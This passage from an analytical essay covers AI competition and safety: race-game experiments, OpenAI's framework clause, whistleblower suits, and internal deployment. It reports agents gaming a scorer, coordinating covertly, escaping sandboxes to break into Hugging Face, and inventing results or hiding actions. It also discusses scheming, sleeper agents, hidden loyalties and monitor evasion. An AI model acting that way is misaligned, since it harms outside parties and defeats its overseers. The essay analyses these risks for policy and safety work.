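| One chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 for the Unsafe player | 103 for the Unsafe player | 99 for the Unsafe player |
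| Both choose Unsafe once, in the same round | 59 each | 56 each | 54 each |
| Both choose Unsafe in the same five rounds | 60 each | 43 each | 32 each |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

A single Unsafe move is very tempting because, even with a 90% maximum, it turns a tie worth 59 points into a probable win worth 99. If the rival matches the move, the advantage disappears and both players have a reason to try again, much like the undercutting in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two players who keep making Unsafe moves at that maximum will end with almost nothing. With a 10% maximum, two players who race as fast as they can do slightly better than two cautious ones, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same feature when the hazard is low.

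Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. One possible reason the extra risk made so little difference is that the reward for edging ahead once, shown in the table, is nearly the same in both groups (103 points against 99).

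The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing how people behaved. These players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But they took part later than the others, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. When Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference after the first round was too small to distinguish from chance. So it is unclear how much the players cared about the size of the risk.

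### Do players copy a reckless rival?

After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players whose own last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it (a coefficient of about 0.61), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The estimate is larger for players who had also just chosen Unsafe.

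A second version of the analysis, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high. This result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). It is hard to say which version is closer to the truth. Players were paired at random, so if two players became alike, they may have been copying each other, and the second version would then underestimate the effect.

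The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the last round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averages over all these situations gives no sign that followers are more reckless than leaders. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders are probably people who would choose it anyway, which could mask a real fear of falling behind. The experiment therefore does not settle whether leaders or followers are more dangerous.

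The players also risked very little. They got £2 for taking part and at most £5 more, and none of them had a board, a regulator or a reputation to worry about. More importantly, every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. The experiment can therefore show how people behaved while competing, but not whether competition made them less careful. Even for behaviour during the competition, Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game, not just on the rival's last move.

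The game also limited the harm from a setback to the winner, whereas a disaster caused by a real AI system might hurt rivals and the public as well. This difference could bias the results in either direction. People who care about others might take fewer risks if everyone could be harmed, but a selfish player would take more if most of the harm fell on others.

Nothing in the game was secret. Players saw each other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The researchers recommend more transparency between real developers, but their results suggest that players are more likely to do what they see a rival doing, whether that is being careful or taking risks.

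### What would show that competition was to blame?

To blame competition for a dangerous release, one has to show that the company knew about a safeguard it left out and would have used it if its rivals had been further behind. Even a monopolist might overlook a danger, or knowingly leave out a safeguard because it was expensive or because an impatient chief executive wanted a launch.

Good evidence that competition weakens safeguards would be an internal message citing a rival's launch date as the reason for cutting a test short, or a company restoring the test once that launch slips. Companies keep such messages private, so their absence from the public record is only weak evidence that competition is harmless. The rumour that may have hastened ChatGPT's release in 2022 suggests that competition can speed up a launch, but not that it leads companies to drop safeguards.

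### A safety framework that depends on rivals

OpenAI has said publicly that it could change its safeguards because of a rival's conduct. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from deploying a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements".

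OpenAI set conditions for making this adjustment. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics still objected to the clause, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. One reason for concern is that OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met the conditions. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations.

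Whether the clause is reasonable depends on the kind of harm. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, criminals can use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to help them prevents less harm than before, and relaxing that refusal may add little harm. This reasoning fails for accidents. If OpenAI's agents break out of a test and attack another company, as they did to Hugging Face in July 2026, a competitor's carelessness does not reduce the harm. Two developers with weak containment create roughly twice the danger of one. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out relaxing containment, if OpenAI applies it honestly.

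The clause could encourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to race if it does not, and OpenAI's clause is a mild, public version of that threat. If every developer adopted and followed the clause, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards. But a single careless developer would release all the others from their usual requirements, though each would still have to remain somewhat safer than the developer it was responding to. Their safeguards could still fall a long way, though they would not have to fall all the way, as the undercutting team's do in the 2013 model.

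Secrecy limits what the clause can do. It applies only when a rival releases a model, so a rival that used a dangerous model only internally would not trigger it. OpenAI would also need to know the rival's safeguards, which are easier to test on a public model than on one available only to selected customers.

The clause may not last in this form. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, both of which concerned what OpenAI's own models could do.

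### Has less time for testing meant less safety?

The month OpenAI published the clause, The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. On its face, this is what the race models predict, because OpenAI had far more competition in 2025 than in 2023.

But a shorter review is not always a worse one. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by more detailed reviews, and a computer can run in hours a set of questions that would take human testers weeks. The faster process is worse if it misses dangers that the slower one would have caught. There is some reason to worry about this, because automated tests are good at checking for known problems, while people with time to experiment are more likely to find new ones. To show that competition was responsible, though, one would need to know not just how long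 the review took but also which tests OpenAI dropped and whether it would have kept them with no rival close behind.

Two lawsuits give much more detail about what happened inside companies. People who lost their jobs filed both, and what follows is their account unless otherwise stated.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in November 2025, two months after it fired him. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his central claim that Figure dismissed several of his concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid robot to market quickly. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports his claims that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting system or risk assessment process,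 and that the only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing.

Gruendel says that the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer approved his first safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. In early 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in people's homes. Gruendel wrote a plan for this, but Adcock skipped the meeting about it. Prospective investors later saw a fairly thorough safety plan and liked it. Gruendel claims that the company's leaders then weakened it.

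That July he measured how hard the robot could hit and calculated that its blows had more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. In another incident, he says, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door and narrowly missing an employee. He pressed for an emergency stop button, and the company began work on one but largely abandoned it. He also says that Figure removed a safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

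Figure's spokesperson said that the company had fired Gruendel for poor performance, called his claims "falsehoods" and promised to discredit them in court. If Gruendel's account is accurate, the company gave him a $10,000 raise and praised his work the day after the impact test, which casts some doubt on Figure's explanation. But his performance could have declined over the next two months, and these reports mention no court ruling that supports either version.

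Even if all of Gruendel's claims are true, they are clearer evidence of haste and indifference than of the effect of competition. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel's lawyer blames a "rush to market approach". Figure has competitors, but it also had investors to satisfy and a forecast of more than 200,000 robots working in factories and homes by 2029. A company with no competitors might also have rushed to meet that forecast. Removing a safety feature for the sake of appearance has no obvious connection with competition, unless the company thought a better-looking robot would outsell its rivals' robots.

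The second plaintiff, Devin Kim, was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. He sued in 2026, shortly before xAI's parent company, SpaceX, planned to go public. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, Kim says Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

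Kim comes closer to blaming competition when he says Ba indicated that he "would rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one", according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. People judge a model's performance largely by comparing it with others, so a developer with no rivals would have less to fear from a mediocre model. Kim also accuses Ba of misrepresenting figures about a coding model to avoid an audit required by European Union rules, and says that Musk eventually had to step in. If that is right, the company's owner and one of its founders faced the same competitors but disagreed about how much safety to give up, so competitive pressure alone would not explain the decision.

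Kim's complaint also cites an incident in which Grok produced extremist rants and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised at the time and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim thinks the incident proved his warnings right. Both explanations could be partly true, since better testing might have caught the outdated code. Kim now leads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on AI risks, which gives him relevant expertise but also an interest in being seen as right.

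As reported, neither man connects a dropped safeguard to a particular move by a particular rival. Their evidence that speed took priority over safety would be strong if a court accepted it, but their evidence about why is much weaker. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common such conduct is, since a company that listens to its safety staff is unlikely to face one. They may still be useful because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages, including any that could show whether a rival was the reason.

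### When the harmful feature is the one that sells

A robot that punches refrigerators endangers its maker's own staff and customers. According to Trout's argument about customers, competition should reward the safer robot, at least once buyers can tell which one is safer. But before robots go on sale, the people near them are mostly employees, who would have to change jobs to work with a competitor's robot instead.

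Companion chatbots are a harder case. Their makers compete for people's time and affection, so a chatbot that flatters its users, or makes them feel guilty about leaving, might win customers from a more honest one. The users it harmed might be the last to notice, because the harm would feel like enjoyable company. Competition could then make the product worse even if nobody rushed or skipped a test. The evidence to look for might be a maker's decision to keep a feature it knew was bad for users, for fear of losing them to a rival, rather than a cancelled safety review.

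### Slowing down alone

Competition does not always beat caution, since OpenAI paused work more than once in 2026 while its rivals were free to continue. After the attack on Hugging Face, it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer, according to Axios. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. This puts OpenAI at a direct disadvantage in a race, because it could have used that computing power to make its models more capable.

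In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had also barred its models from the internet during training.

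OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed tests of safety and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, but OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November, so it lost one release but stayed in the competition. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

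These decisions are evidence against the claim that no developer can slow down unless its rivals do too. They are weaker evidence against the claim that competition reduces safety, because the September pause lasted less than a month, much shorter than the Chinese developers' lag behind the American ones. A developer with a lead of that size can spend a few weeks on safety without losing it, as the 2013 model would predict. The pause carried a greater risk of falling behind Anthropic, which was a much closer competitor.

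OpenAI also had reasons to stop even if it cared more about winning than safety. Its agents had already attacked another company, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about their unauthorised activity. Another such incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, the pressures Askell and colleagues describe in other industries. A dishonest model would also be a bad product. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the incidents may have convinced OpenAI that the hazard was higher than it had thought, and a leader facing a high enough hazard does better to slow down even if its rival keeps racing.

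If so, the pauses are evidence that developers respond to dangers once they are visible and expensive. They are weaker evidence of how developers treat dangers that have yet to cause an incident, where competition has more room to do harm. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 is a better example of caution in advance, and it probably cost the company more, since OpenAI's chatbot reached the public first.

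OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before it announced this on 23 October. That delay was short compared with the examples in the previous section, but a rival that had decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know when the pause ended. Outsiders also had trouble judging how much safer OpenAI had become. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but The Indian Express reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

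## What harm can an AI system do before outsiders know it exists?

Well before a model goes on sale, it can harm people outside the company that built it, because developers let new models run code and use company systems during testing. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. Worse dangers, such as a hidden system that corrupts its successors or helps a few people take power, are still hypothetical, but they have become more plausible now that developers use their best models for AI research.

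### From training to internal use

A new model starts acting before its training is over, because reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks such as repairing a program. Developers run many of these attempts in sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers, so that mistakes don't affect anything important. Testers may also switch off some of the model's safeguards to find out what it could do for a criminal who bypassed them.

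If the model seems useful, employees start working with it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that this internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the one customers eventually get. It may be able to change the company's code or use the computers on which the company trains its models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how researchers can also ask it to generate training data or help design the rewards from which a later model will learn. Eventually the company releases the model, sells a cheaper one distilled from it, or retires it before any customer has used it.

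An AI system can exist for months before outsiders know about it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

A model can still be internally deployed after it goes on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that what matters is whether a model does privileged work for its developer, even if customers can use it too. A model that might be harmless in a customer's chat window could be dangerous with permission to edit training code. An idle, unreleased model poses a different problem, because outsiders cannot tell how much damage a thief could do with it.

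The public has a stake in how a company uses AI internally, even if every product the company sells is safe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that when a company uses its best systems for research, those systems influence what it releases next and when.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI started training the experimental model on 7 May, according to a timeline that Willison (2026) compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* recounts that agents OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another began exchanging notes that month. By late May, some had reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a further alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. OpenAI took the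 affected system offline and rebuilt it in early July. On 8 July, the agents found another way to communicate.

Over the next several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill. Many treated their tasks as impossible and looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead, and the attack grew out of that effort. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reports that the attack also affected two other companies.

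OpenAI found out almost by accident that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials, but Willison notes that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, about a week after the attack, and announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research would review the agents' behaviour. The public did not hear about the missed warnings until 26 August, when OpenAI's technical report and the outside review came out.

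METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review by two METR employees and a Redwood contractor, found that the agents had developed a division of labour. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and of 30 agents whose records were sampled, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. Some agents accepted failure on their own task to help the group, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

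In its report on the whole two months, OpenAI blames alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. If so, a stronger sandbox would have contained these agents without changing what they had learned to do.

The outside review had serious limits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the weeks in which its staff had missed the warnings. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the reviewers had only a few days in OpenAI's offices. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident they would have caught it if it had lied.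 Hjalmar Wijk, one of the reviewers, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

Secrecy probably played a fairly small part in the attack. Hugging Face could not have known that it would be a target even if OpenAI had announced the experimental model in May. OpenAI's bigger mistake was to keep testing after staff had seen agents reach the internet. But an outside evaluator who knew about that might have pressed OpenAI to stop during the six weeks between the first warnings and the attack.

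Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, including an internal one, had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Axios reports that Meta also said a model had hacked real systems during testing before release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. The true number is presumably higher, since METR could count only the incidents that someone had noticed.

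### How far ahead are internal models?

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It refers to three unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5 was therefore about twice Opus 5.5's lead over Mythos 5.1.

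Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to customers in November, roughly two or three months after Model 3 finished training. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that it is a variant of Model 3 and reasonably close to Model 4. However, METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one released.

A three-month deployment lag conceals more progress when a company is moving faster. METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If the pace has doubled, a three-month lag now hides as much progress as a six-month lag used to. This matters for any agreement to pace development, because a rival that measures only the length of the lag could think that secrecy had stayed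 the same.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that using AI to do the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes simply add together, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. Anthropic employees using the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

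Even a doubling may be too high an estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress on messier ones, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts predicted. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so Naam's evidence does not directly contradict METR's, but it suggests that a four-point lead on an index may matter less in a real laboratory than it sounds.

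### How a hidden system could do worse

Stix and colleagues describe two serious risks of internal deployment. The company could lose control of its AI systems, or a few people could use them to gather power unnoticed. Both risks are more worrying if research also speeds up where outsiders can't see it.

A company could lose control of its AI if a system schemes, meaning it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training might produce such a goal by accident, much as OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded exploiting the environment. The system would then behave well in tests, and the company would use it to help build the next model. It could alter training data, overlook faults in the new model or weaken the tools for monitoring it. The new model would be more capable, and the company might give it more access. After a few rounds, every system the company could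 use to check for scheming might be scheming too.

The company could break this chain at several points. It could test a new model for scheming before allowing internal use, and limit what the model may change. It could also require people to review any change to training or monitoring, though they would struggle to keep up with thousands of agents. Using an older, well-understood model to check the newer one's work would also help, as long as the older model could follow that work. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a better test score, which is far from planning to shape their successors. But the reviewers depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that people may soon need AI to investigate AI.

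AI development can accelerate in secret without any system misbehaving. Researchers use a good model to build a better one, which then speeds them up further. If the company keeps its best models to itself, outsiders will judge its pace by older ones. This has already happened to some extent. Anthropic's documentation for the released model Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small and well within the uncertainty, but a larger one would leave governments and companies preparing for slower progress than was taking place.

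Shortages of computing power or data could slow this process, but METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would do so within 12 months, though it was not confident in that conclusion. Otherwise, someone has to know how fast the process is moving and be willing to act. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also objected that Anthropic had neglected the possibility that research could speed up greatly before full automation. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra said in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger its threshold for automated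 research. Outside reviewers can expose such a disagreement, but the company still makes the decision.

AI workers could concentrate power by replacing people whose cooperation a leader would otherwise need. Someone planning to break the law normally has to persuade engineers, lawyers or soldiers to help, and some of them will refuse or warn others. An executive with exclusive access to very capable agents might need far fewer accomplices. The agents could find ways to influence officials or break into an opponent's computers, and institutions that did not know such agents existed would be slow to respond. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups.

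To prevent this, Stix and colleagues recommend rules about who may use an internal system and for what, a board and a separate team to supervise its use, and disclosure of its capabilities to selected government agencies. These measures work only if the people they are meant to restrain cannot waive them. Disclosure to a single agency could make matters worse if that agency's leaders were the ones seeking power, so informing several bodies that answer to different people would be safer.

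### Could a model have a hidden loyalty?

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about hidden loyalties, because a model could secretly serve someone who no longer controlled it. Other companies, or even an army, could buy the model and run it themselves, and it would still favour whoever had arranged the training. If the model then helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.

Hidden loyalty in AI models is worrying even if nobody has built a fully loyal model, because researchers have shown that parts of the idea are possible. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment that produced "sleeper agents", models that pass safety tests but misbehave under specific conditions, and a 2023 study that manipulated a model's output with as few as 100 corrupted training examples. Both results concern fairly simple behaviour. A useful hidden loyalty would be harder to create, because the model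 would have to recognise opportunities its trainer had not foreseen and take them without raising suspicion.

A tester who can only talk to the finished model may miss a hidden loyalty that appears only in situations the tester never thought to try. Access to the training data and to records of who changed it would make the loyalty easier to find. A company could also require several people to approve each change to training, so that one executive or engineer could not add a loyalty alone. This would not help much if the whole leadership was involved, and outside auditors would then need access to the data and records too.

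Competition between developers helps protect against loyalties planted in AI models. A government that buys from several developers can have one company's model check another's work, and a loyalty planted at one company would not automatically affect the others' models. This protection would be weaker if a single developer supplied everyone, or if all the others distilled their models from its outputs.

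### When is secrecy safer?

An unfinished model may be safer inside the company than outside it. AI Frontiers mainly warns about hidden systems, but it also supports developers spending months testing models before release. Developers can use that time to fix faults, or to give security firms early access so the firms can repair weaknesses before criminals get a similar model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if somebody finds a dangerous use for them.

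Thieves also have more to gain from an internal model than from one already on sale, because stealing a developer's newest model may let a foreign laboratory catch up, while a released model would still leave it behind. In 2024, RAND proposed five levels of security for AI developers, from one that stops amateurs to one designed for the most capable attackers. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5, a 2025 model, Google claimed only the second level. The highest level would be very expensive and might slow research, so a company in a race has a reason to delay it.

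Keeping a model's existence secret does not by itself protect it from theft. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about its model designs, and in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A spy who already knows where to look gains little from a public announcement. Secrecy mostly affects people who are not trying to break in, including those who might have asked how well the company was guarding the model.

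It therefore makes sense to consider secrecy towards thieves and secrecy towards overseers separately. Thieves want the weights and the methods for producing them, while overseers mainly need to know what a model can do, what the company allows it to do and what has gone wrong. Overseers can learn most of this without a copy of the model. Informing them still carries some risk, because each additional person who knows a secret may reveal it, but a company can reduce that risk by vetting the overseers and having them work on its premises.

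METR's November assessment shows where this separation becomes difficult. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, though it refused a few requests, and then removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He has a point, since the details needed to verify why research sped up are often ones a rival could copy. Gan's argument for immediate publication depends on every company publishing, so it gives Anthropic little reason to change its mind.

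The public cannot see the evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's. Zvi suggests that Congress demand the full report. That would widen oversight without giving rivals the methods, if Congress kept them confidential.

Fear of theft is a much weaker justification for the limits on the Hugging Face review. The reviewers were already inside OpenAI's offices reading its agents' messages, so it is hard to see how letting them examine May and June as well would have helped a thief. OpenAI might have wanted a quick answer about the most important week. Whatever the reason, the restriction prevented independent reviewers from examining the period when the company's conduct was most open to criticism.

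### Could a company hide a great leap?

Sceptics think a company would struggle to make a huge advance in secret. It would need enormous sums for computing power, and investors want to see products and revenue. The data centres are large enough to see from space. Hundreds of employees might know, and some would talk. Keeping the best model from customers could also slow its development, because the company would lose their feedback.

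AI researchers disagree about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on this. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants who thought the capabilities would spread pointed to commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The group is small, and its predictions about what companies would do don't show that a secret could last.

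The need for money may be a smaller obstacle to secrecy than it looks. One participant expected companies to train a powerful model, keep it to themselves, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers and investors would then see a healthy business but not its best model. Outsiders would also learn little from looking at data centres, which look much the same from outside whether their chips are answering customers' questions or running thousands of research agents.

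Staff who might speak out are a stronger safeguard for now, as the rumours about the first Claude suggest. But a company that automated much of its research would need fewer people to know what was happening, and it could monitor its AI workers far more closely than its employees. An employee who spoke out would also have to convince people who have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. A rumour may make a rival hurry, but a regulator would need evidence before ordering a company to stop.

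The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for an advance that takes years, since leaks would have time to accumulate and somebody would have time to confirm them. If AI-driven research produced the same advance in a few months, outsiders might know that a company had something new but not learn how capable it was until the company had used it.

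## What happens when agents built for opposing aims meet?

The evidence gives limited support to the idea that the best protection against a rogue AI agent, or against a company that gathers too much power, is a large number of rival agents with different owners. Some people hold this view because another agent might notice a dangerous agent in time to stop it when people might not. But agents that should compete sometimes cooperate at the public's expense, the stronger agent tends to win, and the contest can harm people who have no part in it.

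Domin wanted his National Robots to hate one another so that they could never unite against people. Modern versions of this idea are less hostile. When Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, he told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs could probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain the few who do harm. The science-fiction writer David Brin argued in Wired in 2023 that AI systems with separate identities could compete to expose each other's misdeeds, as opposing lawyers do.

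The argument needs three premises:

1. The agents stay opposed, so they don't join forces against the people they are supposed to protect.
2. They are evenly matched, so none can simply overpower the others.
3. Their conflict does not hurt bystanders.

It is hard to prevent both collusion and destructive conflict between rival agents. If any gain for one agent is a loss for the other, they have no reason to collude, but they also have no reason to hold back. Agents with enough shared interests to avoid a destructive fight may also have enough to cooperate against everyone else.

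### Three ways groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination means that agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as they do in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two. This is a problem for the premise that agents are evenly matched, because it may take several weaker agents to stop a strong one, and their combined strength is no use if they fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common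 as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

Agents with partly different goals are in conflict when they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any of the others. One set of experiments tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Anyone else who depended on a collapsed lake would also have lost it, so conflict can harm bystanders too.

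Agents built for opposing aims may collude, meaning that they cooperate where people want them to compete. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that adjusted their prices automatically. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The competing stations' software seems to have learned to stop undercutting nearby rivals.

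### Do rival agents stay opposed?

Sellers can keep prices high without ever discussing it. Suppose that two shops sell the same product at a high price and each earns $50 a day. If one cuts its price slightly, it will take all the customers and earn almost $100 that day, but the other will retaliate and neither will make any profit afterwards. Let δ be how much a shop values tomorrow's profit compared with today's. Keeping the price high is worth

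50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ),

which is at least 100 when δ is at least 1/2. So two reasonably patient shops will leave the price alone. With n shops, each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by undercutting, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Ten shops would need a δ of at least 0.9. In this simple model, having many rivals does make them more likely to stay opposed.

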